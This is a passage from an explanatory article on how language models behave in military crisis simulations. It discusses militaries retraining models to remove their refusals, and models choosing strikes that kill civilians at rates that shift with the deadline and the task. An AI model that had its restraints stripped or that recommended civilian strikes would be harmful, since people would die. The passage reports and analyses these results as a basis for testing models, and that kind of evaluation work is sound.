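Militaries are also likely to use modified models. Drinkall expects public models' tendencies to persist after retraining for military use, because entrenched biases are hard to remove. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the restraints may be less durable than the concepts. If so, a model whose developer had removed its refusals so that it would discuss strikes freely could still fully understand who would die, but be much less influenced by that understanding.

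Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, because each model faced the same crisis with the same options. An army could use them to see that LLaMA-3.1 was a worse choice than Gemini-2.5, though newer models have since replaced both. It would have to put officers through the same simulation, as Drinkall recommends, to learn whether 0.9 civilian strikes per run is better or worse than people manage. It would also have to test each model on the task that model would perform, with the deadlines and wording that planners use, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed with the deadline and the exchange rates changed with the task.
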